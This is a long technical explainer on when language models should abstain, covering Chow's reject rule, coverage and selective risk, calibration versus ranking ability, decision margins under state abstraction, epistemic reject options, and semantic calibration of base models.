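# Adapting next-token predictors for decisions that include abstaining: preserving decision margins

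## Background: predicting text and deciding when to answer

Foundation models are large machine-learning models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best known are language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. People use them to answer factual questions, search company documents and carry out tasks in software, and in many of these uses a wrong output is worse than no output. A system that acts on a model's outputs must therefore determine which option is best, how much better it is than the next best (the decision margin), and whether to abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer or act, for example by replying "I don't know" or passing the case to a person.

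### Tokens, logits and the training loss

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. It predicts the next token from the previous ones and repeats this step to produce a completion (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*).

At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

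p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A gap of 1 always makes the token with the higher logit about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

Training adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss, the average over N positions of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed token:

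L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives the observed token a probability of 0.5, its loss at that position is about 0.69, compared with about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, minimizing this loss is the same as maximum-likelihood estimation, which fits a probability distribution to the distribution of the training text.

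### Base models and post-training

Developers call this first stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. A base model can do useful work with a suitable prompt, but Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, caution against expecting too much from a model trained only to predict the next word. A question in a web page may precede an answer, another question or an advertisement, and a good predictor of web pages has to assign some probability to each.

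Post-training shapes how the base model responds. One way is to continue training on examples that the developers selected, typically pairs of a request and a good response. The loss is usually still cross-entropy, often computed only on the response tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring responses more probable. The grader may be a second model fitted to human preferences or an automatic check against a known answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version in which the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the training signal for each depends on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. This method suits abstention because the developer can set rewards to any number and so score an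 error below an "I don't know", whereas a plain count of right answers scores both the same.

### Abstention as a third outcome

Most tests of language models give a wrong answer the same score as no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

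Some exams for people score a blank differently from a wrong answer. India's JEE and GATE have deducted marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates who know the deduction can work out when a guess is worth making.

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes systems that give no output when they abstain from those that hand the case to another model or to a human expert. Consulting an expert takes time, and the expert may also be wrong. The simplest way to score abstentions is to give them all the same fixed value, usually zero.

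### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points (the Greek letter lambda, any number from zero upwards) and an abstention scores 0. Let p be the correctness probability, the chance that the answer the model would give is right. The expected score of answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so answering is better exactly when (1 + λ)p − λ is above zero, which means

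p > λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. At the threshold itself the two choices have equal value.

With λ = 4 the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A model with a 70% chance of being right should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5. At 90% it should answer, because the expected score is 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = +0.5. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies this penalty to commercial assistants that search a collection of documents before they reply, reasoning that they should answer when they are at least 80% confident and otherwise decline. The assistants received only the questions and were not told about the penalty, so the test measured how they abstain by default.

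The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.75 for λ = 3 and 0.9 for λ = 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.) With λ = 0 the threshold is zero, and the rule reduces to ordinary accuracy scoring, where guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow derived it for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), though his version minimizes losses, while the one above maximizes points. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) give the general form, which is to choose the label with the smallest expected loss and abstain when that loss exceeds the loss from abstaining. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, shows how to convert the point system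 into Chow's. Relative to a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + λ. Dividing both by 1 + λ gives a loss of 1 for an error and 1/(1 + λ) for an abstention. When λ = 4, the loss for abstaining is 0.2, so Chow's rule is to abstain when the chance of error exceeds 0.2.

Recent work uses several such scales. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, shrink both the reward and the penalty so that neither exceeds 1, while Kalai and colleagues prefer to give partial credit for abstaining. For a threshold of 0.8 the versions look like this:

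| Scale | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors (He and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| Bounded reward and penalty (Terven and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Credit for abstaining (Kalai and colleagues) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chow's costs, where lower is better (Jiang) | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

All four lead to the same decisions. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, does not change the threshold. The threshold depends on the difference in score between an abstention and an error, divided by the difference between a right answer and an error.

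Whether a model should abstain also depends on the number of possible answers. In a yes-or-no question, the more probable answer has a probability of at least 0.5, so a threshold below 0.5 never leads to abstention. Jiang notes that Chow's rule for two labels rejects cases only when the rejection cost is below one half, which corresponds to a penalty above 1. In an open question, the most probable answer can have a probability far below 0.5. For example, a model's best guess at a stranger's birthday may be right once in 365 times, so even a small penalty makes abstaining better than guessing.

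*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule requires only determining which side of the threshold a probability falls on. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a system does not need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96. If the system places every case on the correct side, as the rule assumes, its answers will be right at least 80% of the time, because each has a probability above 0.8 of being right. He and colleagues describe this as idealized behavior, not an empirical guarantee, because a trained model may follow the rule imperfectly and its uncertainty may not match its true chance of being right.

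### Coverage and selective risk

Evaluating a system that may abstain requires two measures rather than a single accuracy figure. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If a system receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 54 of those right, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 6/60, or 10%.

Neither number is enough alone. A system can reach a very low selective risk by answering only the easiest question it receives, and one that always abstains makes no errors (its selective risk is undefined, because the number of answers in the denominator is zero). The penalty λ combines the two numbers into one score. With λ = 4, the system above scores 54 − 4 × 6 = 30 points, or 0.30 per question.

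Suppose the same system had been forced to answer the other 40 questions too and had got 16 of them right, for a total of 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy over all 100 questions would rise from 54% to 70%, but its score would fall to 70 − 4 × 30 = −50 points, or −0.50 per question. An ordinary leaderboard would rank this second policy higher. The first policy is better for any penalty above two-thirds of a point, because the 24 extra errors then lose more points than the 16 extra right answers gain.

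An operator who cannot put a number on λ can instead set a limit, such as the highest acceptable selective risk or the lowest acceptable coverage, and then optimize the other measure. Franc and colleagues proved that these formulations and Chow's all lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts cases with expected loss below a cutoff and rejects those above it, with a possible random choice for cases exactly at the cutoff. The formulations differ in how they set the cutoff, but they all depend on ranking the cases from safest to riskiest.

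### Calibration and ranking ability

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways, calibration and ranking ability. A score is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are right. Ranking ability is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones.

On the same 100 questions, a model that reports 70% for every answer and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated, but its reports give no information about which 30 answers to withhold. At a threshold of 0.8 it abstains on every question and scores zero, and at 0.6 it answers every question, including the 30 it gets wrong. A second model gives the same answers but reports 90% for 60 of them, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.8 it answers only the first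 60 and scores the 0.30 per question calculated above.

A common measure of ranking ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Terven and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. Every comparison is a tie for the model that always reports 70%, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The second model reaches about 0.79.

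The reverse failure also occurs, in which a model's scores rank its answers well but don't match how often they are right. For example, a model could report 52% for every right answer and 51% for every wrong one. Its ranking would be perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but an operator who took the scores literally and set a threshold of 0.8 would withhold every answer. This failure is easier to fix, because the operator can use questions with known answers to fit a new scale that moves the scores towards the observed frequencies and keeps their order. Rescaling can't help the model that always reports 70%, because every answer would still get the same score.

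### What the training loss leaves out

For example, a training text might contain the question "What is the capital of Australia?" followed by "Canberra". For simplicity, each city name counts as one token. One model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4. Another also gives "Canberra" 0.6, but gives the other 0.4 to "I", the first token of "I don't know". Both models have a cross-entropy loss of −log 0.6, about 0.51, at this position, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If each model samples its reply from these probabilities and λ is 4, the first has an expected score of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1.0 and the second has +0.6.

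A base model learns to produce the words "I don't know" because they occur in its training data, but the loss treats them like any other text to predict. In the simplified setting that Kalai and colleagues analyze, the training text for a given question contains the right answer some fraction of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time, and a model that fits the text well reproduces those proportions. The proportions reflect how often writers declined to answer. Whether the model should decline depends on its own chance of being right and on how much harm an error would do to whoever relies on it. Next-token training has no term for that harm and no separate action of abstaining to weigh against it.

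## What a decision margin is and what it means to preserve it

Under Chow's rule, whether to answer depends only on the chance that the best answer is right. In *Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions*, a position paper for a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, Tanwisuth and Leja instead propose considering how far the best option is ahead of the next best.

Tanwisuth and Leja start from reinforcement learning, where researchers often simplify a problem by treating situations as the same if they have the same best action. This keeps the best policy (the rule for which action to take in each situation) but discards information about how confident to be in each choice, which a system would need in order to abstain. They would represent a situation by both its best action and the margin by which that action beats the alternatives. The system would abstain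 when the margin is small, without needing a separate confidence check added afterwards.

They name three difficulties. The first is computational, because finding a margin requires the values of at least the two best actions, and there may be very many actions to compare. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different replies of 20 tokens. The second is statistical, because a system has to learn which situations need which margins without seeing the true rewards or the penalty for deferring. A hospital's records, for instance, show how a patient fared on one treatment but not how they would have fared on another. The third, which they call epistemic, is how to set the threshold when people don't know or don't agree how bad an error is compared with a deferral.

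Tanwisuth and Leja suggest that these gaps may be more than technical. In their view, optimization, the search for the action or policy with the highest expected reward, may be the wrong way to think about systems whose main challenge is recognizing when confident action is unsafe.

### Defining the margin

Let Q(s, a) be the expected value of taking action a in state s, where a state is a situation in which the system has to choose. If a₁ is the best action and a₂ the second best, the margin is

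m(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

In a one-shot decision, Q is the expected reward of the action. In a sequence of decisions, it also includes the rewards that follow if the system chooses as well as possible afterwards. Reinforcement-learning researchers called the decision margin the "action gap" long before the workshop paper, as in *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015).

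For a system that answers questions, the margin in value follows from the probabilities. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses λ points, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of (1 + λ)p − λ. The margin between the best and second-best answers is therefore (1 + λ)(p₁ − p₂). With λ = 4 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the margin is 1.5 points.

A margin in logits can rank the same questions differently from a margin in probabilities, because the gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 differ by 0.10, and their logits differ by 0.22. Probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 differ by only 0.08, but their logits differ by 1.61. A cut-off is therefore ambiguous without a stated scale.

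### What merging states can hide

A state abstraction is a mapping that treats different states as the same for the purpose of choosing an action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives the example of an agent in a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect what it should do, so an abstraction can keep only the agent's distance along the hall.

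The loosest useful condition for merging states is that they share a best action, which makes the abstraction policy-preserving. Jong and Stone (2005) introduced the related idea of policy irrelevance in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. They call a feature of the state irrelevant if some optimal policy does not use it.

Suppose a system chooses between two actions. In state A they are worth 0.90 and 0.20, and in state B they are worth 0.56 and 0.54. The first action is better in both states, so a policy-preserving abstraction may merge the states. The margin is 0.70 in A and 0.02 in B. If the two states are equally common, the merged state has average values of 0.73 and 0.37, and its margin is 0.36. A system that abstains whenever the margin is below 0.10 abstains in B before the merger but acts in both states after it.

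Averaging can also make the system abstain when it should act. If A makes up less than about 12% of the cases, the average margin falls below 0.10 and the system abstains in A too, giving up an action worth 0.90. Recording the smallest margin in the group instead of the average would make the system always abstain in B, as it should, but also always abstain in A.

In a sequence of decisions, merging states that share a best action can even make the agent learn a worse policy. Jong and Stone describe a small problem in which one opening move earns more immediately and the other leads to a better position. Merging the two later positions makes both moves appear to lead to the same place, so the agent learns to choose the move that earns more immediately. One-shot decisions don't have this problem, because no later state affects the value of the action.

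Abel compares several stricter conditions. They differ in which of two quantities they keep, the margin and the value of the best action:

| States may merge if they share | Keeps the margin | Keeps the value of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | No | No |
| The best action and its value | No | Yes |
| The softmax of their action values | Yes | No |
| The value of every action | Yes | Yes |

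If states can merge whenever they share the same best action and its value, a state with action values of 0.90 and 0.20 can merge with one at 0.90 and 0.88, although their margins are 0.70 and 0.02. The softmax condition keeps those two states separate. However, it allows the state at 0.90 and 0.20 to merge with one at 0.70 and 0.00, because softmax depends only on the differences between values. Only the last condition preserves both the best action's value and the margin, and it permits the fewest mergers.

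Exact equality is rare in practice, so researchers also study approximate versions. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) includes a version that merges two states if each action's value differs between them by at most a small amount ε (epsilon). The best and second-best values then each differ by at most ε, so the margins differ by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.01 and a cut-off of 0.10, merging could put a state on the wrong side of the cut-off only if its margin lies between 0.08 and 0.12. States A and B would stay separate, since each action's value differs by 0.34 between them.

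### Preserving margins in a language model

A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and the final layer computes the logits from that list. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes networks trained by reinforcement learning in a similar way, with the internal representation acting as a state abstraction and the remaining layers estimating values from it. If two prompts produced the same hidden state, the model would give both the same logits, even if one had a clear best answer and the other a near tie.

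Hidden states are unlikely to match exactly, because each contains thousands of numbers that can vary continuously. It matters more whether a later step, such as the final layer or a small added classifier, can recover the margin from those numbers. The resulting score is useful if it ranks cases by margin or puts each case on the right side of the threshold, even if it doesn't give the margin's exact size.

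A score can have one of these properties without the other. If it keeps the order but uses the wrong scale, the operator can move the cut-off, as with confidence scores. A score that puts prompts on the correct side of the cut-off but in the wrong order is harder to fix. Suppose three prompts have true margins of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.02, and the cut-off is 0.10. Scores of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.05 reverse the first two prompts but still put all three on the correct side. If errors later become more harmful and the right cut-off rises to 0.50 in true margin, only the first prompt should get an answer. No cut-off on these scores can achieve that, because the second prompt scores higher than the first. Keeping the order is the stronger property, and it still helps when the right cut-off changes.

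### Cases where the margin misleads

A rule based on the margin can fail even if the system knows every value exactly. Suppose that abstaining means passing the case to a person, and that this is worth 0.60 in every state. The margin rule abstains below 0.10, while the value rule acts only if the best action is worth more than 0.60:

| Case | Action values | Margin | Margin rule | Value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
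| State A | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.70 | Act | Act |
| State B | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.02 | Abstain | Abstain |
| Two equally good actions | 0.90, 0.90 | 0 | Abstain | Act |
| The better of two bad actions | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.30 | Act | Abstain |

Ties between good actions are common. In Jong and Stone's experiments with a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, some squares had more than one equally good move for reaching the passenger. A system that abstained on small margins would needlessly stop the taxi on those squares. Making an exception for exact ties would not help much, because near-ties, such as values of 0.90 and 0.89, cause the same problem.

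A large margin means only that one action is much better than another, and both may be harmful. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw, 2025) studies an extreme case in which the system can only commit or abstain, so the only margin is between those two choices. Abstaining always earns zero, while committing can do irreparable damage.

The right decision about abstaining can be the same for two questions even when the margins between their two most likely answers differ. For example, one question has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has a leading answer at 0.50 and ten others at 0.05 each. The margins are 0.01 and 0.45, but the leading answer is equally likely to be right in both. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4, answering either question has an expected score of −1.5, so the system should abstain on both. If an error loses only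 0.5, the system should answer both, for an expected score of 0.25 on each.

The margin is still informative about these two questions. On the first, an error of just over 0.005 in each of the two leading probabilities could change which answer ranks first, though choosing the less probable one would lose little. A clarifying question would also help more on the first, since separating the two leading answers would nearly settle it, while on the second, ruling out any one alternative would remove only 0.05 of the probability.

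### Comparing acting with abstaining

These cases suggest that abstention should depend on the value of acting compared with the value of abstaining, regardless of the value of the second-best action. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that use language models to carry out tasks, compares the value of acting with the value of each alternative, including asking a question, deferring to someone else and stopping. Chow's rule is the special case in which abstention is the only alternative and has a fixed payoff. According to the survey, two tasks can have the same risk of failure even though a quick question would rescue one and it is too late to help the other. Neither the risk of failure nor the margin between the two best actions distinguishes these tasks.

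One could defend margins by counting abstention as an option. Research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, already does this. In *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice*, abstaining is an action whose payoff is always zero. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* gives abstaining either a fixed penalty or a guaranteed reward.

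In the table above, counting abstention as an option worth 0.60 solves the case of two bad actions, because abstaining then ranks first, 0.20 ahead of the better action. In the tie between good actions, the margin between the top two options is still zero, so the useful figure is the 0.30 gap between the best action and abstaining. This gap's closest counterpart in a language model's outputs is the commit-abstain margin, although a gap between logits need not match a gap in value.

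Counting abstention as an option also changes which states can merge. When abstaining is worth 0.60, the best choice is to act in state A and to abstain in state B, so even an ordinary policy-preserving abstraction has to keep them apart. If abstaining were worth only 0.50, acting would be best in both states and they could merge. But a system that merged them then could not separate them if the value of abstaining later rose to 0.60. Keeping the values themselves avoids this problem but requires a larger representation.

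The margin rule is exactly right under one particular payoff. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study how to learn treatment rules from past data, and in their setup abstaining earns the value of a random guess plus a small bonus. With two actions and a bonus of b, abstaining is worth (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 + b. Acting is better when

Q₁ − (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 > b

which means that Q₁ − Q₂ > 2b. A bonus of 0.05 gives the cut-off of 0.10. Abstaining is then worth 0.60 in both A and B, where a random guess earns 0.55, but it is worth 0.95 when both actions are worth 0.90.

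Which rule fits therefore depends on what happens after the system abstains. The margin rule fits if someone will still choose between the same two actions with little idea which is better. For example, a clinic with no recommendation might assign one of two standard treatments by lot. If abstaining leads to an outcome that doesn't depend on those actions, such as a machine staying off, the system should compare that outcome with its best action.

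Margins also matter because real systems only have estimates of the values. If each estimate is wrong by at most e and the estimated margin is more than 2e, the action that ranks first must be the best. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) gives a similar condition for merging. The best action still ranks first if the error from the abstraction is at most half the smallest gap between that action and any worse one.

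With e = 0.05, errors in the estimates can't change which action ranks first in state A. In state B, the estimates are 0.56 and 0.54, but the true values could be 0.51 and 0.59, and the system would then lose 0.08 by taking the first action. In general, choosing the wrong action loses at most 2e minus the estimated margin. A small margin is therefore a good reason to abstain when the estimates are poor and abstaining loses little, but a weak reason when the estimates are accurate.

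Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that repeatedly decides whether to eat cake. Eating earns one point but leads to a bad state half the time, and declining is better by only ε. An error of ε in the estimates can make the agent eat cake at every opportunity.

To widen the gap, they changed the learning rule so that it lowers the estimated values of inferior actions but keeps the best action ranked first. In the cake example, the gap grows from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2), where γ (gamma) is the weight on future rewards, so at γ = 0.9 it is about 1.8 times as large. They also tested the rule on a simulated bicycle, where each step lasts a hundredth of a second and contributes little to success. The agent learned to balance and reach its goal in fewer rounds of training than with the standard rule. These results support the view that small gaps are fragile when estimates contain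 errors. The size of a gap also depends partly on the learning rule, so a cut-off chosen for one rule may be wrong for another.

### Real ties and scarce data

A small margin can mean that two options are about equally good, or that the system has too little data to tell which is better. Researchers call uncertainty from randomness in the outcome aleatoric, and uncertainty from limited data epistemic. More data reduces only the epistemic kind.

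Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, derive a rule that abstains only because of scarce data. It uses expected regret, which is how much worse the system's prediction is likely to be than that of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The system abstains when the expected regret exceeds a chosen cost. If every error costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the expected regret for a question is

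E = average over plausible models of the highest probability − highest average probability

Two yes-or-no questions can have the same margin but different expected regret. For the first, plentiful data show that "yes" is right half the time, as with a fair coin. For the second, the data leave two equally plausible models, one in which "yes" is right 90% of the time and one in which it is right 10% of the time. The average probability of "yes" is 0.5 for both questions, so the margin is zero and Chow's rule treats them alike. The expected regret is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the first and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the second. A system that abstains when expected regret exceeds a rejection cost of 0.2 answers the first question and abstains on the second.

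Whether the system should answer the coin question depends on the penalty for an error. An ideal predictor would also be wrong half the time, so guessing has zero expected regret, but with a penalty of 4 its expected score is still −1.5. Expected regret measures how much the prediction could improve with better information about the true probabilities, so it is useful for choosing between answering now and collecting more data. If a wrong answer could do serious harm, the system also has to consider the total chance of error, which is 0.5 for both questions.

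Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated data by fitting curves to noisy points, with 3,000 trials at each of several sample sizes. They compared it with a rule based on total uncertainty and with one that ignored epistemic uncertainty. Their rule had the lowest regret across levels of coverage at every sample size. With little data, it performed almost the same as the rule based on total uncertainty, because most of the uncertainty then came from the lack of data. The result confirms the mathematics, but the rule is designed to minimize regret. The simulation also allowed exact calculation, while Franc and Paplham expect real tasks to require heavy approximation.

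Scarce data can also make a real tie look like a clear preference. Jong and Stone found that after a short training run, actions of equal value could have noticeably different estimates. They therefore trained the same system 25 times and tested statistically whether one action did at least as well as the others across the runs. On the taxi grid, the test gave values close to 1 where a single move was best and intermediate values where several moves tied. Similarly, Sawarni and colleagues find a set of policies that all perform nearly as well as the best one and base abstention on where those policies disagree.

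### Whether optimization is the wrong lens

Several of these rules for abstaining come from optimization. Chow minimized expected loss, and Franc and Paplham minimized expected regret. Both results treat abstention as a possible output with its own loss, so neither requires a system to act when it is uncertain. But both require someone to specify that loss. Tanwisuth and Leja's case is therefore strongest when people dispute the losses, because there is then no agreed quantity to optimize. Large action spaces and missing rewards make optimization harder, but they don't show that it has the wrong aim.

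Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, question reward maximization for a different reason. They argue that the theory behind it assumes states that contain everything relevant to the future, while agents based on deep networks construct their own states, which may never meet that standard.

*Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities* (Tanwisuth, 2025), a separate draft, shows what an alternative might involve. It considers a system with several internal predictors that each score every action between 0 and 1. Before acting, the system checks that merging cases has hardly changed its policy and that any reasonable weighting of the predictors would give nearly the same policy. It abstains if either check fails.

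Suppose one predictor scores two actions 0.90 and 0.20, while another scores them 0.20 and 0.90. Each action averages 0.55, the same as if both predictors had scored both actions 0.55. A rule based on the average margin would abstain in both cases. The check on weightings distinguishes them because trusting one predictor more than the other changes the choice only in the first case. However, two predictors that agreed on scores of 0.10 and 0.05 would also pass the check, even though both actions are poor.

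The draft still uses constrained optimization in its practical method for deciding which cases to merge, and someone has to choose how much disagreement to tolerate. If the tolerance is too low, the system will seldom act. In *Alignment as epistemic system governance under compression*, a later funding proposal that builds on the workshop paper, Tanwisuth says one likely cause of failure is that the checks may trigger abstention too often in realistic settings.

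## What next-token training provides for decisions and what it omits

A system that abstains by any of these rules needs estimates of how good its options are, which in question answering mostly means how likely an answer is to be right. A base model gives a probability for each possible next token, and researchers have usually found these probabilities well calibrated. In a multiple-choice test, the whole answer is one letter, so that letter's probability can serve directly as the probability that the answer is correct.

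Open questions are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share a meaning but start with different tokens. Calibration on tokens alone also guarantees little. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give the example of old models that predicted each word from the previous two and were calibrated on tokens, but mostly wrote gibberish.

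### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, study semantic calibration, which is calibration about the meaning of an answer. For each question they draw 50 responses at temperature 1, which samples tokens with the model's own probabilities. They then reduce each response to a short standard form. Simple text processing is enough for one-word answers and for the final line of a written-out calculation. For full sentences, a second language model (Qwen3-14B-Instruct) extracts the answer. On factual questions, the second model also judges whether two short answers agree, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" are grouped together.

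The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70, and the model is counted as correct if "Paris" matches the reference answer. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if its accuracy at every confidence level is about equal to that confidence. For example, it should be correct on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.70.

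Next-token training does not explicitly require this property, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models should acquire it. Their argument has three steps, with different degrees of support.

### Step one: calibration and the loss (proved)

Suppose that on the questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, the largest group is right only 60% of the time. On those questions, we could multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by about 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. This simple adjustment would lower the group's share from 70% to 60% and the average loss per question by about 0.023 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural).

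Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated about its most likely answer if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The adjustments they consider can multiply the probability of the largest group by any factor between about 0.37 and 2.7, as long as the factor depends only on that group's current probability.

The proof looks at the slope of the loss. Let τ (tau) be the logarithm of the factor, so that τ = 0 means no change. At τ = 0 the slope is

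slope = semantic confidence − observed frequency

In the example, the slope is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so a small reduction in τ lowers the loss. If confidence and frequency match, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in τ, no change in τ can lower it. The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping responses, but it requires cross-entropy or another proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one.

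Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Nakkiran and colleagues also proved an approximate version. For cross-entropy, a model whose confidence is off by c on average could lower its loss by at least 2c² through such an adjustment. This guaranteed reduction is 0.02 nats when c = 0.10 but only 0.0008 nats when c = 0.02, so training pushes much less strongly against small calibration errors than large ones.

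### Step two: what pretraining leaves unused (conjectured)

The theorem does not show that any actual model is calibrated. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves few simple adjustments that would still lower the loss. They take this assumption from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues, who proved only that when small networks can express a set of adjustments, a somewhat larger network that minimizes the training loss has little left to gain from them. Actual pretraining follows gradients for a limited time and need not find that minimum.

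A model can satisfy the assumption without being the best possible predictor, but the test questions must resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions, because the text people write about them often favors the wrong answer.

It may also explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident even though they too train on cross-entropy. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, so they end up with a model whose loss could easily be reduced.

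### Step three: adjusting an answer token by token (partly proved)

A language model can only change the probability of an answer by changing the probabilities of tokens. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities for its first token, before it has written anything that mentions Paris. This is easy only if the model can predict which answer each possible beginning is likely to produce.

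For a token t, let g be the chance that a response continuing with t will end up in the largest group. The adjusted probability is then

new p(t) ∝ p(t) × (1 − g + g × e^τ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose a response can begin with "Paris" (probability 0.5, always leading to the answer Paris), "The" (0.4, leading there half the time) or "Rome" (0.1, never). The confidence in Paris is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. To bring it down to 0.60, the model has to change the three probabilities to about 0.43, 0.44 and 0.13, and then also favor Paris less after "The".

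Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can compute the new probabilities from the old ones if it has access to these values of g. They conjecture that training will find such a circuit. For practical use, they simplify the condition further by considering only the start of the response. A base model should then be semantically calibrated if it could easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, without needing to predict which answer is correct.

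Even if all three steps hold, the result covers only the probability of the most likely answer, which is the number Chow's rule uses. The decision margin also depends on the probability of the second most likely answer. The argument does not extend to calibration of every answer, because the necessary set of adjustments is too large to learn from examples. A model could therefore be right that the most likely answer has a 60% probability but wrong about whether the second has 35% or 5%.

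Calibration is also an average, so a model that gets 70% of its 0.70-confidence questions right might get 90% right in geography and 50% in sports. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model can be expected to be calibrated on each subject separately if it can easily recognize the subject, because correcting its confidence on sports alone would then be another easy improvement. If the model cannot distinguish the kinds of question, the average can hide overconfidence in one of them.

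### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt included five worked examples. The models had to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets only, by chain of thought, writing out their reasoning before the answer.

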